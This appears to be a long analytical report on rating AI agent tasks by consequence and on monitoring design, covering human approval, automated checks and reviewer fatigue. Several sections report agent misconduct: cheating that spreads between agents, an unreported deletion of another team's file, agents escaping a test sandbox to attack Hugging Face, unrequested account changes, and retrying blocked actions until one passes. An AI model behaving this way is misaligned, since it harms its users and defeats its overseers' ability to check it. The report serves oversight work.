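| Where the damage occurred | Episodes with damage | Hard to reverse | Share hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or the task in progress | 1,040 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Project, such as a commit to the wrong branch | 254 | 4 | 1.6% |
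| Environment or configuration | 29 | 1 | 3.4% |
| External systems | 49 | 5 | 10.2% |

Damage to external systems was about 100 times as likely to be hard to reverse as damage to code. Experts can often tell in advance where an action will take effect, which is another reason to include the location in task statements.

Eleven cases are very few, however, and one language model labelled both location and severity. Its severity labels matched the experts' agreed labels only 64% of the time, and the two experts had agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A few mislabelled episodes could therefore change the table a lot.

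People were also watching the agents. Of the problems whose resolution appeared in the log, 91% were fixed by the agent only after the developer objected. An agent working unattended might have done more lasting damage.

#### Scoring severity

Some researchers have tried to put a number on severity itself. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. Part of the test was a simulated airline help desk, where the models worked on 26 tasks such as refunds and changes to bookings. A language model read the record of each task, looked for broken rules and scored each error from 0 to 10. The researchers converted the scores into weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. For each task with a violation, they kept the highest weight, *w*, and calculated:

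harm score = 1 − average *w* across the tasks with violations

A higher score means less serious violations. Tasks without violations don't count, so an agent can't improve its score by doing more easy work.

Most violations were of low to moderate severity, and high-severity ones were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind, and the newest models broke the fewest rules. Serious damage was also a tiny share of the problems in the coding logs.

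The score would be poorly suited to testing task ratings, though, because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low one. Suppose one agent has nine low violations and one high, and another has ten medium ones. The first scores 0.675 and the second 0.5, so the first looks safer, even if its one high violation deleted a customer database. The labels are also lenient, because the conversion treats a score of 6 to 8 as medium, although the judging model's instructions call it "high".

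Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may be an unreliable judge. They exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. No one rated the tasks beforehand, so the results show how serious the violations were but not whether experts could have predicted them.

### A test for agents

A company that uses an AI agent could run the test that the Air Force couldn't. It would rate the tasks first, then count every action and measure the damage per mistake.

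Thompson and Ruck assembled their first accident data before they collected the ratings, so some supervisors may have been remembering accidents instead of predicting them. To avoid this problem, the invoice company should have its experts rate the whole task inventory before they see any error data, set its cut-offs, and save a dated copy. If the experts can raise a rating after something goes wrong, it will look as though the rating predicted the error.

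To test the ratings, the company has to look for mistakes in every task, including those the experts consider harmless. If people check every payment but no ledger entries, they will find mistakes only in payments, and the ratings will appear right even if they are wrong. To avoid this, reviewers who haven't seen the ratings should check a random sample of actions from each task.

Monitoring also distorts the loss data. When someone stops a bad payment, the company loses nothing, so the tasks with the best checks may look the safest. The company should record each mistake that a check caught, estimate what it would have cost, and keep those estimates separate from actual losses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, similarly separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed was possible. For example, it counts a coding agent's deletion of a live database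 as realized harm, but not a demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, because there was no record of harm to a customer.

The company should record losses in dollars where possible, along with the hours it took to repair the damage and whether anyone could reverse it. It can then test whether the consequence ratings rise with the average loss per mistake, and whether the monitoring levels, which may also reflect error rates and reversibility, rise with the average loss per action before any check.

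The company also needs to compare the ratings with simpler methods. In the Air Force study, hazard ratings looked useful until Thompson and Ruck compared them with exposure. A manager could sort the same tasks in ten minutes, or the company could use a rule, such as checking anything that moves money, deletes records or changes who gets paid. Each method would get the same number of reviews, and the best method would be the one whose reviews covered the most loss. An expert panel is worth its cost only if reviews based on its ratings cover more loss than reviews based on the manager's ten-minute sort.

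#### Mistakes that are too rare to count

Rare tasks are the main obstacle to testing whether ratings predict harm. The invoice company would need many years of records to estimate the error rate for bank details accurately, and it couldn't use a year without mistakes to estimate how much one would cost.

Serious damage is rare even in large datasets. Tang and colleagues found 11 hard-to-reverse cases in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,900. At that rate, it would take about 94,000 sessions to collect 50 cases, and even 50 would be few for comparing ratings across dozens of tasks. Few companies could collect that many sessions alone, but a vendor could combine the logs of many customers if they all used the same task list.

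A company can measure the consequence of an error without waiting for a real one by making mistakes on purpose in a copy of its systems. For example, it could enter a wrong account number and see whether any check catches it before the next payment goes out. When it measures the agent's error rate with made-up requests, it should repeat each one several times, since Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

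The company should check its findings on later months before relying on them, because a formula that fits old mistakes may do much worse on new ones. If it switches to a new model partway through, it has to measure the error rates again, but it can usually keep its estimates of what each mistake costs, since a payment to the wrong account, for example, costs the same whichever model sent it.

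## What ratings of single tasks miss

Even ratings that passed such a test would treat each task on its own. A task can be correctly rated low for consequence of error and still lead to serious harm. A mistake in it may carry over into later work, or the agent may do something that isn't on the task list. The setting may make mistakes more likely, and the agent may cheat.

### Mistakes that carry over

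The invoice company gave the task of reading an invoice the lowest consequence rating because correcting a misread figure costs about $5. But the agent reuses that figure when it posts the invoice to the ledger and pays the supplier.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced how errors spread in this way in 95 failed runs from two public collections. In these runs, teams of agents mostly looked up answers to questions. A language model read the whole log of each run and recorded where the error behind the failure began, how later steps reused it, and what could have stopped it.

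The errors usually happened early. In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median error came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong information and used it again. Failures tended to show later when agents misread information than when they invented facts, with a median of 8.5 steps after the error compared with 5.

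In 71 runs the first error was in a plan, a belief or a note of the facts rather than in an action, and 24 errors began while an agent was deciding what to do. A scheme that rates actions can only catch errors like these later, when a tool call relies on them.

In 68 runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only 7. An agent or a program flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error, usually because the agents changed their next action without correcting the belief that had caused it.

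Wang and colleagues also had the model judge which safeguards would have reached each error:

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Goal and limits of the task fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside system before acting | 43% |
| Rule for stopping when the agents are stuck | 40% |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |
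| Human review | 33% |

Returning the agents to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In most of the others, they would have followed the same bad plan again.

These shares are estimates, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. The labels also come largely from the model. In 59% of the 88 runs, it put the error within one step of the mistake that human annotators had marked as decisive. The researchers checked by hand the 11 runs where it put the error later than that mistake, but they had no people label the runs independently with the same method. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how many early errors did no harm. And because almost none of the runs touched a shared system, the study provides little evidence of how much harm carried-over errors do.

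#### Rating a step by what depends on it

The invoice company can allow for this by adding the later losses to the rating. Each week its agent misreads 10 invoices and gets 0.6 payments wrong, at $4,000 each. Suppose every wrong payment began as a misread invoice. Then 6% of misreadings reach a payment, and the average loss from a misreading is

$5 + 0.06 × $4,000 = $245

Having a person review each invoice the agent reads would then prevent an average loss of $1.96, up from 4 cents but still less than the $3 the review costs. A 5-cent automated check that caught 60% of misreadings would prevent an average loss of $1.47, up from 3 cents. Invoice reading should therefore move from logging to an automated check.

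The check would be worth having even though people approve the payments. If the approvers caught 80% of the wrong payments, the check would still prevent about 32 cents of loss each time it ran. They may catch fewer, because an approver who compares a payment with the ledger will find the same wrong figure in both.

A cruder version of this rule would give every step the highest rating among the steps that depend on it. Nearly everything the agent reads could affect a payment, so nearly everything would need approval. To avoid this, the company needs at least a rough idea of how often a mistake gets through to later steps.

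The effect of an early mistake on an agent's later actions is hard to estimate from logs. They can show that a payment used the same figure as an earlier reading, but not that a mistaken belief shaped the agent's plan. It is easier to check again just before the harm would happen. Before a payment goes out, a program could read the amount on the original invoice and compare it with the amount about to be paid. This would catch a wrong amount whichever step introduced it. Longer chains of tasks need a hazard analysis of the whole system.

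### Actions that nobody listed

Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the account still had the wrong name.

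An expert listing the tasks in that job would have written something like "Ask a colleague for information" and rated it 1. No one would have thought to list renaming a user account. Comparing the list with the agent's permissions might have revealed the omission, but an administrator's account allows many actions.

Users often complain about agents that do more than they asked. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 such reports from sites including GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorised access, with some reports in more than one category. It rated the harm as irreversible or critical in 121 cases. The reports are unverified and, like bug reports, probably overrepresent severe failures. Nobody has compared them with a task inventory,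 so it's unclear how many of these actions a careful analyst would have listed.

The best defence is to treat an unlisted action as high-risk until someone has rated it. The system compares each tool call with the conditions in the task statements, and a call that matches none of them waits for a person's approval, which allows it to run once. The experts then rate the new task before it joins the inventory, so a busy approver can't add it permanently with one click.

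Human job descriptions often end with "other duties as assigned". An agent's task inventory can't include a line like that, because every unlisted action would match it.

Whether the rule works depends on how finely the company has divided the agent's tasks. If the agent in the chat example had a separate tool for each function, a program could have recognised the renaming as unlisted and stopped it. If it worked through a web browser, a broad task statement such as "Use the chat website" would have covered the administration page too. Either way, the rule would have allowed the message to the wrong colleague, because sending messages was part of the job. The agent made only two changes outside itself during the run, and the rule would have caught at most one.

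### The same task in a different setting

Giving a task a single rating assumes that its risk stays about the same from day to day. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Workerville* by giving six models the same 210 tasks under 16 organisational set-ups. Each task gave the agent a way to do harm. The set-ups differed only in how the agent's supervisor treated it, what fellow agents encouraged, and what the agent's long-term memory recorded about earlier work. Language models then judged whether the agent had disclosed information without authority, done something destructive or delivered poor work.

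With every influence neutral, the agents did at least one of these in 26.7% of runs. The rate rose by 42.7 percentage points when a pressuring supervisor replaced a supportive one, by 39.8 points when reckless fellow agents replaced cautious ones, and by 33.5 points when a resentful or careless memory replaced one that favoured caution. Each change raised the rate for all six models.

Unauthorised disclosure rose from 16.5% with no bad influences to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with all three, so the effects didn't simply add up. Good influences didn't always help either. When an agent had a bad memory, giving it both a supportive supervisor and careful colleagues raised the overall rate of unsafe behaviour by 14.5 points, and Luo and colleagues don't know why.

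The size of the supervisor effect needs careful interpretation. Part of the effect comes from the agent following instructions, because the pressuring supervisor explicitly asked it to skip approvals, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. The tasks were also designed as traps, so ordinary work would produce lower rates.

Other agents can strongly influence an agent even without giving it instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Cheating meant getting work past an automated check without doing it properly. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour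 cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results cast more doubt on measured error rates than on ratings of consequence. A wrong payment costs the same whether or not the supervisor was rude. But the company may have measured its agent's error rate while the agent worked alone, with an empty memory and polite instructions. If the error rate for supplier emails rose as steeply as disclosure did in *Workerville*, it would go from 1% to 3.6%, just below the 3.75% at which a $3 human review would pay for itself.

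The company should therefore record the set-up with each error rate, and measure again when the agent joins a team or starts keeping a long-term memory. Sampled reviews can detect unplanned changes, such as a new manager who is always in a hurry. Given Vaid's results, it also seems wise to remove a rejected cheat from any record that other agents can read.

#### Knowing where the job ends

Work psychologists use the term contextual performance for conduct that supports the work around a person's main tasks, such as cooperating with colleagues and following procedures. Task lists tend to leave it out, and Putka and colleagues criticized research on AI and jobs for this omission.

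Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, tested something close to it. They gave agents a job for one day in a simulated organisation, with colleagues played by language models. The 100 tasks covered 60 occupations and were technically easy. The difficulty lay in dealing with other people, for instance in knowing whose approval the agent needed. The researchers graded 566 points, each of them something the agent had to do or had to avoid. Eleven models passed these shares on average:

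| What the agent had to get right | Passed |
|---|---|
| Work, figures and records correct, complete and on time | 89.2% |
| Telling the right people at the right time | 81.7% |
| Honesty | 80.1% |
| Leaving decisions to the people who own them | 74.9% |
| Weighing hazards and uncertainty | 70.4% |
| Keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly | 61.3% |

The agents were fairly good at keeping records, which is a task in most jobs and would normally be in an inventory. They were worse at passing decisions on to someone else, which inventories rarely list as a task.

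In one case, GPT-6.2 Astra, the best-performing agent, acted as a television programming director whose schedule had changed at short notice. It updated the listings and told the newsroom, but in two of its three attempts it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. Most experts would give "Email an advertiser" a low rating, which would be right for most emails but not for an unapproved offer.

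Automated checks may also miss this kind of mistake. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without telling them what to look for. Four of the five flagged fewer than half of the failed runs. The models reviewed the two bad advertiser runs 30 times in total and approved them every time.

A checker needs written rules, such as "Don't offer a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed", so the analyst should note beside each task what the agent may not decide, promise or share. The invoice company might write that its agent can answer a supplier's question but can't promise a payment date. The people who do the work are the best source for these rules, although they don't always follow them. In the simulation, professionals who took the same jobs did about as badly as the average agent at keeping confidences and being fair, though they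 had to learn an unfamiliar company under time pressure.

### When the agent cheats

The formula for deciding when to review an action uses the average loss from a mistake. This makes sense when the agent is trying to do the job and sometimes fails, but much less sense when it takes a forbidden shortcut or pursues some other aim, because the average loss from honest mistakes is a poor guide to the harm the agent would then do.

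The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results for more of the 20 models:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
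| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Clearing temporary storage is the kind of task that experts would rate as minor.

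The exact figures are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests but sells private ones to AI developers. Still, sampling error can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, so a company could change its risk a great deal by switching models, even if the tasks stay the same.

Most of this cheating is corner-cutting to finish the assigned task and doesn't show that the agents had other plans, but its consequences can go far beyond the task. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before the incident, a rater would have given the task "Solve a practice exercise" a 1.

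### Rating an agent by what it could do

Employers have the same problem with people, and the US government deals with it by rating the position. OPM's *Position Designation Tool* helps agencies judge how much damage someone in a position could do through misconduct, and the result determines how thoroughly the government investigates that person's background. Because the rating describes the position, it doesn't depend on the person's honesty.

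The steps are easiest to see in an older version of the system, which the U.S. Marine Corps' *Position Designation Decision Form* sets out:

1. The agency rates the programme the post belongs to as major, substantial, moderate or limited.
2. It gives the post risk points for five factors: public trust, responsibility for money, importance to the programme, authority within the programme, and the supervision the holder receives.
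3. It turns the total into a risk level, then adjusts the level if the post is unusual or out of line with similar ones.
4. It settles the final level, which sets the minimum investigation.

The risk levels are low, moderate and high. The current system also has four steps and covers national security as well as public trust. A post whose holder could do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security is automatically high-risk. This rule works like the veto on tasks with a high consequence rating.

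OPM distinguishes three degrees of supervision, ranging from continual review of all the work by a technical expert to an occasional look by a superior who probably lacks the relevant expertise. This matters for agents because two with identical duties could have very different supervision.

Access can count toward a job's risk even if the holder rarely uses it. The US Geological Survey's *Personnel Suitability Guidance Position Sensitivity and Public Trust Risk Level* lists access to systems of financial or personal records among the duties that can make a job a public trust position.

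The invoice company could rate its agent in the same way, by asking what its login allows instead of what the agent normally does. Suppose the company saved time by giving the agent a finance manager's account:

| What the login allows | Task that needs it | Worst the agent could do | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay any amount | Release a payment | Empty the bank account | Limit the amount per payment and per day |
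| Edit any supplier's record | Change bank details | Divert payments to every supplier | Have a person make the changes |
| Email anyone | Email a supplier | Send out confidential files | Allow only suppliers' addresses |
| Read the payroll | None | Leak everyone's salary | Remove the access |

The payroll row would not appear in a task inventory, because no task uses it. The other rows correspond to tasks, but experts rating "Email a supplier" are likely to picture a badly written email and would rate the task a 2.

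Most of the fixes reduce what the agent can do, so they work whether it makes a mistake or cheats. They also need no reviewer once they are in place. After making these fixes, the company could use the agent's overall rating to set a minimum monitoring level for everything it does. For a high-risk agent, even tasks with the lowest ratings might get an automated check instead of only logging.

The rating could also determine how much testing a model needs before the company uses it, much as a government post's rating determines the background investigation. One useful test result would be a cheating rate like Gray Swan's. A background investigation covers one person, but a test of a model gives the company evidence about every agent that runs on it, and any fault the test misses will be in all of them.

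Like any single rating for a whole agent, this rating couldn't replace the task ratings. There is also no good evidence that it would be accurate. OPM wants agencies to rate posts systematically and uniformly, and they could do that without knowing whether misconduct does the most damage in the posts they rate highest.

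## How many actions would be flagged, and what reviewers can handle

Several of these safeguards give reviewers more work. For example, unlisted actions wait for approval, and a high-risk agent gets closer monitoring of everything it does. A cut-off helps only if reviewers can keep up with the actions it flags and catch the mistakes among them.

### How much a cut-off would flag

Researchers at Stanford have sorted AI work by criticality on a large scale. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude in April and May 2026. A language model judged how hard each task would be to undo, how many people outside the conversation would see the result, and how much harm a wrong result would do. It then chose one of four tiers:

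| Tier | What it covers | Example from the rating instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private work that is easy to undo and has little impact | Drafting personal notes | 20% |
| Operational | Internal work with moderate stakes | Reviewing code for a new feature | 24% |
| Consequential | Work that affects outsiders, is hard to undo or has a high internal impact | Wording a client email carefully | 44% |
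| High stakes | Work that is irreversible or has a major public, financial or legal impact | Filing a compliance report | 12% |

The shares exclude the 34% of conversations that had no task with clear stakes. A cut-off at the third tier would flag 56% of the rest, or about 37% of all conversations. A cut-off at the fourth tier would flag 12% of the rest, or about 8% of all conversations.

The third tier is large partly because a task needs to meet only one of its conditions. A client email can qualify even if the sender could correct it the next day. The shares also depend on the kind of work, so a company can't assume that its own share would be 12%. About 24% of legal and financial conversations were high-stakes, while academic coursework had the lowest average rating.

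The ratings may not be very accurate. For each measure, Shao and colleagues labelled ten conversations from another collection and compared their labels with the model's. The model was right 56% of the time at first, and they revised the instructions until it labelled all of the same ten correctly. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that is right 75% of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 tries.

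The study also looked at chats and excluded Anthropic's agent products. A conversation about a contract may be high-stakes as a whole, but an agent preparing that contract would mostly search files and read clauses. Only the step that sends the contract out could commit the company. If every action had the same rating as its assignment, people would have to approve the searches too.

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude assessed 998,481 individual tool calls, drawn at random from the agents of Anthropic's customers. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 to 10, and the vast majority scored low. Among groups of similar calls, those retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 and those deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6.

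For the online shop, whose agent takes 4,000 actions a day, the choice of share makes an enormous difference. At 30 seconds a review, the work would take:

| Share flagged | Reviews a day | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (consequential or high-stakes chats) | 2,240 | 18 hours 40 minutes |
| 12% (high-stakes chats) | 480 | 4 hours |
| 0.8% (irreversible tool calls) | 32 | 16 minutes |

The lowest figure is probably too low for many office agents. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version of a file. The invoice agent can't take back its emails or payments, which make up 500 of its 2,305 actions a week, or 22%. An irreversible action can still be harmless. Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer, and most such emails do no damage.

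### How well people review

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful reviewers could also have a high approval rate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if one in 100 were dangerous. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests they read plans more closely, although some may just prefer a different plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

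Anthropic tested this directly with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The table compares the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, an automated check that reviews the agent's actions before they run:

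| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

A company that used both would have caught 943 of the commands, only six more than with the check alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

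Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells the product and was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a payment to the wrong supplier might be much harder for a program to detect.

The check does worse on some real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The person who gave the instruction may be a better judge of what they agreed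 to.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved actions as they came up stopped about 60% of those that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do, letting through 96 of 238. Given the gap between 60% and 13.6%, a company has good reason to measure its own reviewers rather than rely on a figure from elsewhere.

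Another group in that experiment wrote rules for the agent before it started. Among the first 94 participants, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved actions one by one. Only 16 of the 94 had written rules, but the result was similar after the researchers recruited more participants. Task ratings are also decided in advance, so they may have the same weakness. A panel that works through a full task inventory may foresee more problems than a single user writing rules, but we shouldn't assume it will.

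Too many prompts can also lead people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those reports, users had let the agent act without asking, because approving each action can mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. Approving the command "python3 setup.py", for instance, means approving whatever code is in that file. According to Anthropic, users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with the permission checks bypassed. A company that sets its cut-off too low may therefore get less review than one that asks for approval only occasionally.

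### Making human approval worth having

The invoice company assumed that its reviewers would catch 80% of mistakes. By the review-cost formula, reviewing a payment is worth the $3 it costs only if reviewers catch at least 37.5%. If they caught 13.6%, each review would prevent $1.09 of expected loss. Reviewing a change of bank details would still prevent $34 at that rate, and $12.50 if reviewers caught only 5%. That could still be worth the price of the review, but it would be poor protection, because $237.50 of the expected $250 loss would remain.

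High-rated actions therefore need more than a prompt with an "approve" button. Despite the trial's results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes sense if those people review carefully, and the earlier post describes replacing careful approval with the automated check as arguably a step backwards. The trial measured what people do when prompts interrupt other work, so it doesn't show how well someone would make one important decision with enough time.

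Running an automated check first can give reviewers that time. Suppose four of the shop's 4,000 daily actions are dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. Anthropic measured the second rate on its own employees' tool calls. The check would block about 20 actions a day, and a person could spend several minutes on each. Nearly one in five of the blocked actions would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. The two rates come from different tests, so this is a rough guide. The check would also miss a dangerous action about every two days, so people should still approve the highest-rated tasks even when the check doesn't block them.

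Many blocked actions never need to reach a person. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it sees and sends the agent an explanation, so the agent can often find a safer way to do the job. Claude Code works similarly but returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Without such a limit, an agent could keep trying variations until one got through. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

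The information shown to reviewers also matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the prompt show whether the user could recover from the action. The most detailed approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows the action's details, the relevant policy, the earlier steps linked to the action and their combined consequences. With this screen, a payment reviewer could notice that three payments, each below the approval limit, were going to the same new account.

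### Whether oversight wears people down

Better prompts may not be enough if people become worse reviewers over months or years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are least prepared for the rare emergencies when they must step in. An accounts clerk who only approves an agent's payments, for example, may gradually forget what a suspicious invoice looks like.

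Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent, the agent may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. A company can make a similar mistake by taking a high approval rate as proof that its agent needs less monitoring.

Much of the evidence for lasting damage comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from developers' descriptions of their own experience. The decline in Anthropic's trial happened within single sessions, so it shows fatigue, not a loss of skill. Some of Anthropic's usage data is evidence against lasting damage. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the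 agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and it argues against rules that would require approval of every action. Its explanation is plausible, but experienced users may have harder projects, and the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes they missed.

People seem to take more care over important work when they are closely involved in it. In the Stanford data, conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of people who used Claude's answer unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. However, fewer people substantially reworked the answer on high-stakes tasks than on consequential ones (52% against 60%), and more asked only for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken oversight where it matters most.

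Even an attentive expert can approve bad work if they see only the result. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a laboratory that was testing AI agents on biology tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

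Reading every step isn't practical either. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents working together on a question about US presidents' birthplaces exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. For a task on how flies walk, the lead researcher on the testing project used a quicker check, a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But the plot could still look right if every label were off by one frame, which could happen if the agent moved data between two programming languages that number frames differently.

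This evidence comes from one laboratory, and the two works aren't independent because Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell. But the plot shows one thing job task analysis could contribute. The experts who rate a task usually know what a wrong result looks like, so the analyst can ask them for the quickest reliable sign of one. For a payment, that might be an amount that differs from the original invoice.

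### From ratings to monitoring levels

On the invoice company's five-point consequence scale, the 2026 Singapore Consensus's advice to match oversight to risk, reversibility and sensitivity could look like this:

| Consequence rating | If the company can undo the action in time | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Logging |
| 2 | Sampled review, or an automated check if it pays for itself | Automated check |
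| 3 | Automated check | Automated check, with human approval for anything it blocks |
| 4 | Automated check and human review the same day | Human approval |
| 5 | Human approval | Human approval with outside evidence, or prohibition |

"In time" means before the harm becomes permanent. The ratings should include losses in later steps. For this reason, reading an invoice moves from 1 to 2, since each misreading leads to an average loss of $245. If an outsider could influence the action, the company should consider the next stricter level. Nobody has tested this table, and its boundaries are judgments that a company should adjust to its own losses and staff.

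Claude Code already sorts actions in a similar way. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, the latter because users can review the changes through version control. Commands, web requests and changes outside the project mostly go to the automated check. Auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, which is a form of prohibition. The sorting depends on what a tool can change and where, much like task statements with conditions that a program can test.

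For the invoice company, the scheme would create this much work each week, if the check caught 60% of mistakes and wrongly blocked 0.4% of correct actions:

| Task | Monitoring level | Actions | Approvals | Blocked actions to review | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Automated check | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Post a ledger entry | Automated check | 800 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Email a supplier | Automated check | 200 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
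| Release a payment | Human approval | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Human approval after a phone call | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| File the weekly summary | Logging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People would look at 384 of the 2,305 actions, or one in six. The 304 approvals come to about 61 each working day, which one person could get through. But the testers in Anthropic's trial were catching almost nothing after 50 prompts. Fifty isn't a general limit, because approving payments is different from approving commands while writing code, but the company would be wise to split the approvals between two people or two parts of the day.

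The company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting mistakes, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. At the agent's current error rate, reviewers see a wrong payment about once in 500 approvals, so they could approve everything for weeks without anyone noticing. If the company planted five wrong payments a week, it would have 50 results after ten weeks. If reviewers caught 40 of them, their catch rate would be 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The system must block the planted payments whatever the reviewer decides.

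Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss mistakes a break, a different task or more training. They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance. They also suggest having staff regularly do the work without AI, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's work gets approved.

### Sampling the low-rated actions

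The company can use the random samples to check whether the low ratings were right, but it should draw them separately for each task. A single sample of 20 actions from the whole week would consist mostly of invoice readings and ledger entries, and might contain no emails.

The reviewers should estimate what each mistake would have cost and compare it with the task's rating. A $40 ledger mistake fits the task's rating of 2, which covers losses from $25 up to $250. If a mistake would have cost $3,000, the experts should reconsider the rating, and perhaps split the task if the expensive mistakes have something in common. The company can also have reviewers check actions that look risky, such as unusually large ledger entries, but it should count these separately because including them would distort the estimated error rate.

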